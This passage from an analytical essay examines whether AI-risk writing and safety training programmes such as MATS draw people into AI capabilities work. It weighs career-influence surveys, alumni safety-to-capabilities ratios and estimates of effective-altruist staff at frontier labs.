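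Yet Mechanize's founders had read the literature on AI risk closely and rejected its conclusion, so they were not acting on a warning. Barnett had argued for some time on effective altruist forums that the usual case for catastrophe was weak and that delay would harm people alive today. The company has since argued that full automation is coming whatever anyone does. This is the second step of the careful builder's reasoning, but without the claim to be more careful than others. The community gave the founders a salary, colleagues, a reputation and several years of practice in thinking about how AI progresses. Mechanize is therefore strong evidence that safety funding and institutions can train people who go on to build AI, but very weak evidence that frightening people about AI makes them want to build it.

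Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for FTX's charitable fund and then on Sutskever's safety team at OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027, that the labs' security was dangerously poor, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund with the same name. The link between warning about AI and investing in it is especially direct in his case, because he did both and the essays also advertised his judgement.

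A fund doesn't build AI. When it buys existing shares in a chip company, the money goes to the seller. Its purchases can still raise share prices and make it cheaper for such companies to expand, but this fund was small compared with the industry's capital spending. By the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, while Mann estimated that the industry was spending roughly $300 billion a year. The essays may matter more than the fund if they persuaded other investors or officials to race, but nobody has measured that.

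Gross, Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison all backed both Aschenbrenner and Mechanize. In 2010 DeepMind's founders had to go to a fringe conference to find one investor. Fifteen years later, people with a background in AI safety could raise money from some of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley, so they no longer had much need to find funding through Yudkowsky's circle.

### The newer warnings

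Two warnings from 2025 reached a much wider public than most earlier ones. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, had more than a million readers in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, came out in September. There is no good public evidence that either has led anyone to start a lab or take a capabilities job. It is early to look, since such accounts can take years to appear. Mann read *Superintelligence* nine years before he described on a podcast how it had affected him.

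Still, a large effect would be surprising now that the labs advertise their plans for AGI themselves. Rodriguez reports that when Kokotajlo talks to researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, they find his scenario less wild than the public does, because many already expect something like it. Such readers can't learn much from it about how powerful AI might become.

The three works also differ in how much support they give someone who wants to build AI. Aschenbrenner tells readers that AGI is near and that the right side has to get there first, which is most of the justification a careful builder needs. *AI 2027* describes a race between an American company and a Chinese one in enough detail that a reader could draw the same lesson, although the race is meant as the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the least support. They argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would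 kill everyone no matter who built it, so a reader who believes them has no reason to think that founding a more careful company would help. Mann is an example of someone who admires such a writer without being persuaded. He named Soares's *Replacing Guilt* as one of the three books he recommends most, and he says it helps him cope with the weight of his job at Anthropic.

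## What people in the field say influenced them

Benjamin Mann joined OpenAI after reading *Superintelligence*, but one founder's story can't show how common that path is. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on field-building there, published the main 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

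One question asked respondents to name the four influences that had mattered most to their current career. It gave them no list to choose from, so they could write anything, and some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Bergal's team sorted the answers by hand. These were among the most common from the 329 people in the 2023 survey:

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
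| 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

MacAskill and Singer are philosophers who write mostly about doing good in general. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Alexander and LessWrong are closer to what the complaint is about. Because each person could name four influences, the share of respondents who credited at least one of these four could be anywhere from 11%, if the overlap was as large as possible, to 21%, if nobody named more than one of them. Considerably more people credited a group or an adviser than credited any single writer.

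The 2020 survey gave a similar result for writing. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit they assigned to 34 listed influences, and gave books, blogs and other content 20–30%. But Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's works were both in the top group, so each had apparently influenced these respondents as much as some organisations had. On the open question, about half of the factors people named had no clear link to effective altruism or related ideas. Although the respondents were chosen for their ties to the movement, they often thought that a supportive family or their own temperament had mattered more.

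Bergal acknowledges the flaws in the 2023 figures. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, which made those organisations more likely to appear in the answers. The funder was also asking about its own grantees, and 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation it was funding. The 2020 results suggest that the way a funder asks can make a large difference. When respondents worked from the list, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences, but without it, Open Philanthropy ranked thirteenth or fifteenth. The 2023 table is based on the open question, which helps, but respondents still knew who was asking.

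The table is also dated, since it mostly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly.

The answers also depend on who takes the survey. The *EA Survey 2020*, by Rethink Priorities, was open to anyone involved in effective altruism and had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's invitation-only survey that year. In it, 32% of people named GiveWell as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, but GiveWell doesn't appear in Bergal's list of common influences. The two surveys asked different questions, but a sample with more people interested in global poverty will naturally credit GiveWell more and Yudkowsky less than a sample of people worried about AI.

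### The people missing from the surveys

The choice of whom to survey is a more serious flaw than any of these for assessing the complaint about AI risk writing. Suppose Yudkowsky's essays moved fifty people into safety work and ten into capabilities work. A survey of people who work to reduce catastrophic risks would find many of the fifty and hardly any of the ten. Its results would be the same if the essays had moved five hundred people into capabilities work instead of ten.

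Rose calls the 2020 survey "primarily data about success stories" and says it captures very little about people who started towards this work and then veered off. The questions also favoured success stories, because they asked what had most increased a person's expected positive impact on the world. Respondents could say that an influence had hindered them, so a safety researcher who regretted a few years of capabilities work could have reported it. But an engineer who read LessWrong, went to train large models and never regretted it would probably not have been invited.

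Bergal includes some laboratory employees in her description of the respondents, but doesn't say how many there were or what they worked on. Most were probably in safety or policy roles, since the foundation was looking for people whose work might reduce catastrophic risks. But lab employees do many kinds of work. 80,000 Hours interviewed Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, in May 2024. He managed more than forty people training its language models. Someone on his team and an interpretability researcher studying the same models would both count as employees of an AI lab.

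The published details of the 2020 survey don't settle the question either. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to do. It had categories for technical AI work, AI policy, and miscellaneous roles, including lab staff who didn't fit elsewhere, but none for capabilities work. An engineer training large models could have been in the technical or the miscellaneous category.

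There is some reason to think a few capabilities researchers were in that sample and counted as successes. OpenAI was one of the more highly rated influences in 2020, largely because its employees said working there had increased their positive impact. Open Philanthropy's advisers had also judged those employees' careers especially valuable. The survey ran from September to November 2020, a few months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 and before Anthropic's founders had left the company. Some of these employees may have helped build GPT-3, or they may all have worked on safety. Either way, the foundation's judgments about which careers were valuable evidently did not reliably separate safety work from capabilities work.

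### Accounts from safety researchers

Short entries in a table don't show how an influence worked, so Bergal published longer accounts from nine people who had started work related to AI safety within about the last five years. She picked people whose work she thinks is valuable, and calls the selection somewhat cherry-picked. The AI model Claude summarised most of their life stories, but their accounts of what mattered most are in their own words.

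Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist who leads research at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* when he was fourteen and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He then went to a summer programme on rationality and made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance, and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". 80,000 Hours persuaded him on a call to try AI safety before he was certain about it, and put him in touch with people working on it. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but took three AI safety internships instead, one of them at DeepMind. He then joined Anthropic, where he found he was well suited to interpretability.

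Nanda read Yudkowsky's fiction as a teenager and went on to do safety work at a frontier lab. He says he would otherwise have been a trader. His case partly fits the complaint that writing about AI risk draws people into building AI, since the labs probably gained a talented employee they wouldn't have had, but he didn't go there to make models more powerful.

Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He went on to study machine learning to prepare for safety work, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Mann read the same book at about the same time and went to help build GPT-3. The book evidently didn't determine what a worried reader would do next. In 2016 a programmer could easily get a job at OpenAI, while a first-year student had years to consider the options. Hobbhahn also had help from institutions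 that came later. He got a grant to do safety research, which he says removed his excuses for not trying it, and then a place at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. He said Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

When Bergal asked Hobbhahn what had been most important, he mentioned the people he looked up to, the grants, MATS and Apollo's first funders, but not the book. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, gave a similar answer. He received a copy of Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived at Harvard, but he credited mostly the students in Harvard's AI safety group, who pushed him to apply for things and made him feel they believed in him.

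The books may have had less influence than their reputation suggests, but people also tend to remember the last influence better than the first, and both men might have ignored a safety group if they had never read about the danger. The same problem affects the 2023 table, where someone who got a book from a university group may have named only the group. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, is a useful exception because he ranked his influences: his university group first, then *The Precipice*, with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story further down.

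Some people thought an influence had mainly got them involved sooner. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, guessed that friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he met his future colleague Tristan Hume by chance at a conference. Without that meeting, he thinks he would probably still have applied to Anthropic, but at least a year later. He credits computational neuroscience for his route there, rather than anything he had read about AI risk. If many people who went into capabilities work are like this, writing about AI risk could have influenced a lot of them while adding only a year or so to each one's time in the field.

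### Accounts from capabilities researchers

Sholto Douglas, then at Google, described on the same episode as Bricken how he came to build large models. He said that Gwern Branwen's well-known 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* had changed the direction of his research. Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had followed LessWrong for years, argued that GPT-3 was evidence that intelligence comes mostly from applying enough computing power to enough data, and that much more capable systems would follow as models grew.

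Douglas already wanted to work on AI. He had studied robotics, and had taken a job at the consultancy McKinsey partly to learn what people did at work and how to automate it. After failing to get into the graduate programmes he wanted, he did his own research from ten at night until two in the morning. When he read Branwen's essay, he became "completely scaling-pilled" and decided that training very large models on text, images and other data was the way to solve robotics. He obtained free computing time from Google and started asking technical questions online. James Bradbury, a Google engineer, noticed the questions because he thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking such things. He helped to hire Douglas.

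The essay therefore didn't draw Douglas into capabilities work, but it may have got him his job at Google. Without it he might have stayed with robotics and never asked the questions that Bradbury noticed. But GPT-3 was public and Douglas was reading papers every night, so he could easily have reached the same conclusion a few months later. He thinks Google has thousands of engineers who could do a well-defined task about as well as he could. If so, the essay affected the pace of AI mainly through his choice of problems, which he considers his real strength. By a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he had moved to Anthropic and was working on scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

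This is a debatable example of AI risk writing drawing someone in. Branwen's essay discusses risk and criticises AI researchers for making reassuring statements about it, but Douglas took from the essay a claim about how to make AI work. He said he was in the field because AI was one of the best chances of "making a wonderful future", and gave no sign that the danger had attracted him. His case is closer to attention hazard than to the careful builder's reasoning, except that the essay explained a promising method as well as pointing to the goal.

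Branwen's own history is more clearly connected to the literature on risk. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen says that an interest in transhumanism, LessWrong and AI risk led him to follow the blog of Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who was extrapolating from the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Branwen thought at first that it was magical thinking to expect good algorithms to appear once computers were fast enough. He changed his mind over several years as neural networks kept improving with size, and wrote the essay after GPT-3 because he was angry at people on Twitter who called the model unimpressive. LessWrong and an interest in AI risk helped Branwen to notice Legg's argument, but the version he passed on to an engineer at Google wasn't about the danger of AI.

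Patel introduced Branwen as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". He may well be right, but a host's introduction is weak evidence, and Douglas is a single case. The cases of Bricken and Douglas also don't show how many researchers came from neuroscience or robotics. While interviewing them, Patel said he had noticed that people think their own careers depended heavily on luck but assume that others would have succeeded anyway. An engineer who says that one essay changed everything may therefore be overstating its effect, and a critic who hears the story may understate it.

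### The missing survey

To find out how often risk writing draws people into capabilities work, someone would have to survey a random sample of technical staff at the frontier labs, using Open Philanthropy's open-ended question about the four largest influences on their careers. The organisers should have no stake in the answer, and the invitation shouldn't mention AI safety, since that would remind people of Yudkowsky before they answered.

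The survey would then ask how each person had divided the past month between making models more capable and making them safer. This would show whether the lab employees who credit Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story work mostly on capabilities or on safety. The survey should also ask what people would probably be doing if they had never come across each influence. Their guesses would be unreliable, but they could still help distinguish someone who would otherwise be trading at Jane Street from someone who would be doing the same job at Google.

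The researchers would also need a comparison group, perhaps machine learning engineers at banks and ordinary software companies. Many programmers have read LessWrong, and if the engineers at banks are just as likely to have read it, reading it can't by itself explain why others went to OpenAI.

Four hundred replies from capabilities staff would give a useful estimate. If twenty of them named a writer on AI risk, the share would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points. A share near the 11% who named Yudkowsky in Bergal's table would mean his writing was roughly as important to the people building AI as to those trying to make it safe. If the share were only 1%, recruitment of ordinary staff would be a minor part of the complaint, though that would be weak evidence about founders.

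Getting enough people to answer would be hard. Open Philanthropy received 217 replies to 242 invitations in 2020, but it paid $200 for each reply and often had someone the invitee knew send the invitation. Lab employees have confidentiality agreements and little reason to help. If researchers invited 1,000 people, 300 replied, and 30 of those credited a risk writer, the true share among the 1,000 could be anything from 3% to 73%, depending on the 700 who didn't reply. A five-minute questionnaire that most people answered would be much more informative than a longer one that mainly attracted LessWrong readers.

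## Where graduates of AI safety programmes end up

Open Philanthropy surveyed people already working on catastrophic risks, so its survey could hardly include anyone whom the same influences had led into capabilities work. Training programmes have a list of everyone who took part. By looking up everyone on it, they could find the graduates who now train large models as well as those who work on safety.

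The published counts fall well short of that. Depending on the source, 56, 18 or 8 graduates work in safety for each one who works in capabilities. Much of the data comes from MATS, a mentoring programme that lasts about three months and had trained 446 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round.

### One graduate in seventy-two

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed graduates of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) about their current work. Seventy-two of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% in safety work. Only 1.4% chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

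But that 1.4% is one person out of 72. Even if the 72 had been a random sample of a much larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would extend up to 7.5%.

MATS quotes three graduates who chose the capabilities label and explains why in an erratum. It originally listed five, but two hadn't finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24 and so fell outside the analysis. Two of the remaining three first answered the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics, but MATS listed them anyway for transparency. Counting all three lowers the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers from 56:1 to about 19:1. That may overstate the share working on capabilities, since safety researchers may also have replied late and been left out.

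The three described their jobs in a few words each. One was on the "pretraining team at Anthropic", and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, before anyone teaches it to follow instructions, and working on it is a clear case of capabilities work. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at a business incubator, which sounds much more like safety work. Between one and three of them could be counted as capabilities workers, depending on how strictly the term is defined.

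### Too few safety jobs

MATS also followed up with the 36 people who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of them replied. Eleven were working full-time on safety, three were unemployed, and one had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. One person is too few to give a reliable ratio, and that role wasn't necessarily capabilities work.

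The follow-up better shows how a graduate might drift into capabilities work. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded. When they left the extension, many worried that the top labs wanted three to five years of engineering experience. Their plans included technical roles in capabilities and general engineering. A graduate who can train models but can't get a safety job is a natural recruit for a capabilities team, even if they still believe AI is dangerous.

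The shortage has probably got worse. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026 alone. Kidd, who runs MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Some people attend several programmes and some already have jobs, but a field can't easily take in half its own size or more every year. Kidd suggests that many of the people it turns away would do best to take a computer science doctorate or a job at an ordinary technology company.

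### Looking people up

Christopher Clay avoided the problem of missing replies by looking graduates up himself. He collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and judged that about 80% were working in AI safety. When a reader asked how many were at frontier labs, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. By his estimates, about 18 graduates were working in AI safety for every one in that frontier-lab group.

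This dataset comes from LinkedIn profiles rather than survey responses, so it includes only people who mention the fellowship there. Clay thinks that between a third and a half of all alumni do. For MATS, he found profiles for 218 of 446 graduates. People who have left AI safety have little reason to keep listing a safety fellowship, which would make the 80% figure too high. But senior safety researchers may also remove it to deter strangers who want career advice, so the figure could instead be too low. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and described the results as directional.

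His 4.5% would include a lawyer or a policy adviser at OpenAI and miss an engineer building more capable systems at a startup, so it doesn't measure how many graduates work on capabilities. It also averages over very different programmes. GovAI, Talos and IAPS prepare people mainly for policy work and Tarbell trains journalists. Few of these people could join a pretraining team, so the share among technical graduates is probably higher. At the extreme, if all 30 had come from MATS, they would be nearly 14% of the MATS profiles.

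### Eight to one

The lowest ratio of safety roles to capabilities roles, 8 to 1, comes from Kidd himself, who cited MATS's data on its alumni's careers over time. He gave it in the 2026 discussion beneath *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, where one reader asked how much field-building leads people into capabilities work and another answered with the 1.4% from the 2024 survey.

He gave no definitions and no count of people, but his figure was seven times less flattering to his own organisation than the one it had published, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

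MATS's newer advertisements don't give the share of alumni who work on capabilities. According to the summer 2026 advertisement, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and MATS specifies in another announcement for the same round that this figure covers people who graduated before 2025. If that figure and Kidd's are both right, about 10% of those graduates work on capabilities and the other 10% do something else. The share in safety work has only risen from 78% to 80% since the 2024 survey, so that figure alone would not reveal the possible rise in capabilities work from 1.4% to 10%.

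| Source | People covered | In safety work | In capabilities work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 who replied | 78% | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
| The same, with the two late replies | 74 | 56 people | 3 people | 19 to 1 |
| Clay's profiles | 647 from nine fellowships | about 80% | 4.5%, at frontier labs outside safety teams | 18 to 1 |
| MATS extension follow-up | 18 who replied | 61% full-time | 1 person, at a frontier lab outside safety | 11 to 1 |
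| Kidd's comment, 2026 | MATS alumni | not given | not given | 8 to 1 |

### How the same graduates could produce such different ratios

Missing replies alone could account for most of the gap. About 85 graduates didn't answer the 2024 survey. Suppose 34 of them were doing safety work, nine were doing capabilities work and the rest had gone elsewhere. Adding them to those who replied gives 90 in safety and 10 in capabilities, or 9 to 1. This split of the missing graduates is invented, but it isn't extreme, because people who have left a field tend to ignore its surveys.

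A few job changes could also shift the ratio. In 2024, 21 of the 72 were independent researchers, who usually live on short grants. One graduate told MATS that such grants had become too stressful. If six of the 21 later took capabilities jobs and nobody else moved, the ratio would fall from 56 to 1 to about 7 to 1. People also move from capabilities to safety, but only one of the 72 worked on capabilities in 2024, so moves in that direction could offset very little of the change.

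Jobs at AI labs are also hard to classify. MATS let graduates label their own work in 2024, so someone who teaches models to follow instructions could have ticked alignment, while the person helping safety startups ticked capabilities. Clay classified jobs by team when he could identify the team. Another graduate in the 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", on a team that deliberately builds misbehaving models to study them. That is safety work, but an engineer on the pretraining team could have the same title, and a LinkedIn profile may list only the title.

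A better classification would have a separate category for work that serves both AI safety and AI capabilities. Half a dozen graduates in that category could change the ratio as much as everything else discussed here.

Kidd's figure is probably the best available guess for MATS today, since it is the most recent and he had no reason to make MATS look bad. The 56 to 1 ratio counts only one person in capabilities, so it is too unreliable to quote. But if 80% of graduates work in safety, there are at least four of them for each graduate in capabilities, even if all the others work in capabilities. Whether that ratio is good enough depends on how many safety recruits it takes to offset one capabilities recruit.

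### A misleading column

As part of a review of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) analysed an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The survey had 123 respondents, 106 of whom MATS could match to application data. A column headed "frontier lab" ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts, which adds up to about 86 of the 106, or four in five. If these figures meant that four in five worked at frontier labs, as they seem to, they would completely change the picture of where graduates end up.

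The neighbouring column lists about 101 of the same 106 people at an AI safety organisation. At least 81 people must be in both columns, so this figure can't be a count of people who work at a frontier lab instead of a safety organisation. The overlap might make sense if MATS counted Anthropic as a safety organisation, or if the frontier-lab column recorded a looser connection, such as having a mentor at a lab. But the summary below the table gives the share at safety non-profits and companies as 50–80% or more, which is a poor match for about 101 of 106. The summary also lists connections and a stronger CV as the benefits alumni credited most, while research and technical skill comes first in the table, with 32 mentions.

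The frontier-lab figures also conflict with other evidence about these graduates. Most of the extension group wanted a lab job but hardly any got one, and Clay found that most of those still in AI safety worked for non-profits. The column is therefore not reliable evidence that MATS supplies the labs with staff. Even an accurate figure would include people on the labs' safety teams, and MATS warns that the survey respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni.

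The skills, CVs and references that alumni credit to MATS probably count as much with a capabilities team as with a safety team. The programme may therefore make its graduates more employable in capabilities work even when it makes them less inclined to do it.

### Nobody has followed the people who were turned away

None of these ratios measures the programmes' effect on participants' careers. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and the Astra fellowship, and found that none had published a comparison group, such as applicants it had narrowly rejected. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. LASR Labs advertises that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but that figure doesn't show how many of the others are doing capabilities work.

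Without a comparison group, Kidd's ratio of 8 to 1 can't show whether MATS adds people to capabilities work or keeps them out of it. Suppose that of every 100 MATS graduates, 80 go into safety work and 10 into capabilities work. If, of 100 similar people whom MATS rejected, 50 went into safety and 15 into capabilities, the programme would add 30 safety workers and keep five people out of capabilities. If those numbers were 70 and 2, it would add ten safety workers and eight capabilities workers.

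Thomas-Walters suspects that much of the apparent success comes from selection. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part for no stipend, and people that keen might well have gone into safety research anyway. Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that none of them would have done so without it. But such a programme could also speed up the careers of those who end up in capabilities work.

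A few graduates told MATS what they might have done without the programme. One probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was good. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer, and thought that staying would have made them a better engineer. MATS may have moved the first graduate closer to capabilities work and the second further from it.

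Thomas-Walters also asks whether an employer would have found somebody equally good without the programme. The answer may differ between safety and capabilities work. If junior safety researchers are plentiful and senior mentors scarce, as Żurek's review suggests, a new graduate who gets a safety job may mostly be taking it from another graduate. A lab that is expanding its capabilities teams as fast as it can hire would gain more from each extra candidate. The programmes would then add more to capabilities work, relative to safety work, than one would expect from counting the graduates in each.

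### What a comparison would need

Programmes already have most of the data needed to compare accepted and rejected applicants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. Some 600 reached the final stage and about 120 of them received offers, leaving about 480 finalists without one. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, since small differences in score are mostly noise. At MATS, mentors ranked the finalists, so the natural comparison would be between the last people each mentor accepted and the next few on that mentor's list.

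Her main proposed outcome is whether someone is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Testing the complaint about capabilities work would require a second outcome, because the first would count both a graduate on a pretraining team and one who has left AI as not working on safety.

The study would also need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in capabilities work from 5% to 10%. That is nearly everyone MATS had trained by the end of 2025, and only some of them were close to the cut-off. Several programmes would therefore have to pool their records, with the applicants' consent or another lawful basis.

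However, borderline applicants may not matter most. An organiser from ML4Good, another training programme, objected that ML4Good runs each course mainly for the best three or so participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. Those three are presumably also the ones frontier labs would most like to hire, and we can't learn anything about them by comparing the fifteenth candidate with the sixteenth.

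Admitting strong applicants by lottery would solve this, and one commenter urged MATS to try it for a single round. Kidd doubted it was worthwhile. He expects AGI within a few years, thinks slightly weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time, and points out that the most important results take six to eighteen months to appear. These objections don't apply to tracing past applicants, since that wouldn't change who gets a place.

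## Counting frontier-lab staff who came from AI risk communities

Measuring how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff came from communities that worry about AI requires starting from the lab's headcount and tracing where its employees came from. Training programmes could not measure this by tracking their graduates, even if they traced every one. For example, Clay's estimate that 4.5% of fellowship graduates work at frontier labs outside the safety teams is a share of the graduates, not of the labs' staff.

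The share of a community that works at a lab can be very different from the share of the lab's staff who come from that community. Suppose 100 members of a 200-person community work at a lab with 5,000 employees. Half of the community works there, but they make up only 2% of the staff. If the community instead has 10,000 members and the lab has 150 employees, those 100 people are only 1% of the community but two-thirds of the staff.

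People in AI risk communities mostly notice how many of their friends took lab jobs, so they can easily overestimate how much of a large lab's staff came from those communities. A visitor who meets many community members at a small lab can wrongly conclude that the whole community works there.

### Thiel's "half"

Peter Thiel gave the best-known figure for a lab's staff. At a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Thiel warned him about the influence of effective altruism at the company. According to The Decoder, which draws on reporting for Hagey's biography of Altman, Thiel said that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

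Thiel was giving an impression, not a count. He didn't work at OpenAI, he was trying to alarm Altman, and people often say "half" when they mean "a lot". Press reports that month put OpenAI's staff at about 770, so half would have been about 385 people. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimated that there were about 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists worldwide. If Thiel meant people like these, OpenAI alone would have employed the equivalent of a sixth of them. That isn't impossible, because the movement grew after 2019 and many people read Yudkowsky without joining anything.

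The staff's behaviour after the dismissal also makes "half" hard to believe. More than 700 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Some may have agreed with Yudkowsky and signed anyway, since they had valuable shares and their colleagues could see who had signed. But if half the company had been his followers, more than about 70 people would probably have refused to sign.

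Thiel was also talking about what people believed, which is different from where they came from. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, describes how the AI safety community's vocabulary spread through the industry. People began discussing their "timelines" (how soon they expected AGI) and their "p(doom)" (how likely they thought a catastrophe was). An engineer who picked up these terms from colleagues after joining a lab would have sounded like someone Yudkowsky had recruited.

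Thiel may have been thinking of OpenAI's safety researchers. Hao writes that many of them were early adherents of effective altruism, and that the growth of the AI safety community in 2021 and 2022 refilled the company's safety group after Anthropic's founders had left. Thiel could have been roughly right about that group even if he was badly wrong about the company as a whole.

### Partial counts

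There is more evidence about Anthropic than about any other lab. Palazzolo's organisation chart for the technology publication The Information, *Anthropic*, put its staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), gives that figure for February 2026.

Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, about 1.5% of the staff, registered for the San Francisco effective altruism conference that month. Three of them were recruiters, who may have gone only to find candidates. Even so, 1.5% is probably an underestimate of the share of staff with ties to effective altruism, because most people with such ties don't register for any particular conference. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab together had fewer than 15 registrations, well under 1% of their combined staff.

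Transformer, which reported the registrations, also guessed that "dozens, if not hundreds" of Anthropic employees have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. On a headcount of 2,000, three dozen would be about 2% and three hundred would be 15%. That range is too wide to be much use. The pledge is also a poor test of whether someone came from an AI risk community, because people can sign it out of concern about malaria without having read anything about AI risk.

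Anthropic employees have given different impressions. Karnofsky, whom Transformer quotes, has written that many of his colleagues have social ties to people who work on AI safety. Amanda Askell told Wired that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation. Both could be right. If 150 of 2,000 employees had such ties, for example, Karnofsky could know many of them even though most employees had none.

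The share is much higher at the top of Anthropic. At least three of the seven founders, Dario Amodei, Clark and Mann, have public ties to the movement. An earlier copy of The Information's organisation chart listed five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that oversees Anthropic. They included Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, the interim head of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures US. The trustees are not employees, but counting only the most prominent people around Anthropic would give a figure many times higher than 1.5%.

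Surveys of effective altruists are of limited help here because the researchers were mostly interested in other employers. In the 2019 survey, 202 of the 456 most engaged respondents worked for organisations aligned with effective altruism. Rethink Charity's companion report on careers also focused on jobs at such organisations. Even a question about frontier labs would only have shown what share of effective altruists work there, which is not enough to work out what share of lab staff are effective altruists.

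80,000 Hours counts the people who find jobs through its job board. It knew of 142 for 2024, but thought its placement figures could be too low by a factor of up to three, which would put the true number as high as 426 (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its *Half-year update* added about 181 placements from a survey of 91 organisations. These totals cover every employer and cause the board serves, from AI policy to global health, so the number who went to any one lab must be much smaller. By comparison, Anthropic was adding well over a thousand people at the time.

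A researcher could also go through the staff's public profiles, but a LinkedIn page lists employers and degrees, not what a person read before choosing a career. Hao adds that many people in the technology industry quickly dropped the effective altruist label after FTX collapsed, though the friendships and ideas survived. A count based on what people now call themselves would miss those who dropped the label.

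### Who counts, and in which jobs

The count depends heavily on who is considered "from the community". The loosest definition would include anyone who had read a book or a few blog posts about AI risk before joining a lab. A stricter one would require membership of a group, such as a university AI safety society, and the strictest would include only people who had received a grant or salary to work on AI risk.

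The table applies these definitions to an invented lab with 1,000 employees: 80 in safety, 300 in capabilities and 620 in everything else.

| Definition | Safety staff | Capabilities staff | Everyone else | Whole lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had read about AI risk | 70 (88%) | 180 (60%) | 150 (24%) | 400 (40%) |
| Had belonged to a group | 45 (56%) | 15 (5%) | 20 (3%) | 80 (8%) |
| Had received a grant or salary | 20 (25%) | 3 (1%) | 2 (0.3%) | 25 (2.5%) |

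A critic could truthfully report that 60% of this lab's capabilities staff had read about AI risk before they joined, and a field-builder could truthfully reply that only 1% had ever received funding from the field.

The capabilities column matters most for the complaint that warnings drew people into building AI. It should include people who only read about AI risk, since a book can change someone's mind without their joining a group. But such reading is so common among programmers that it is weak evidence of why a person took the job. Group membership is better evidence of a real connection, though counting only members would miss someone like Mann if he had read *Superintelligence* alone and gone straight to OpenAI.

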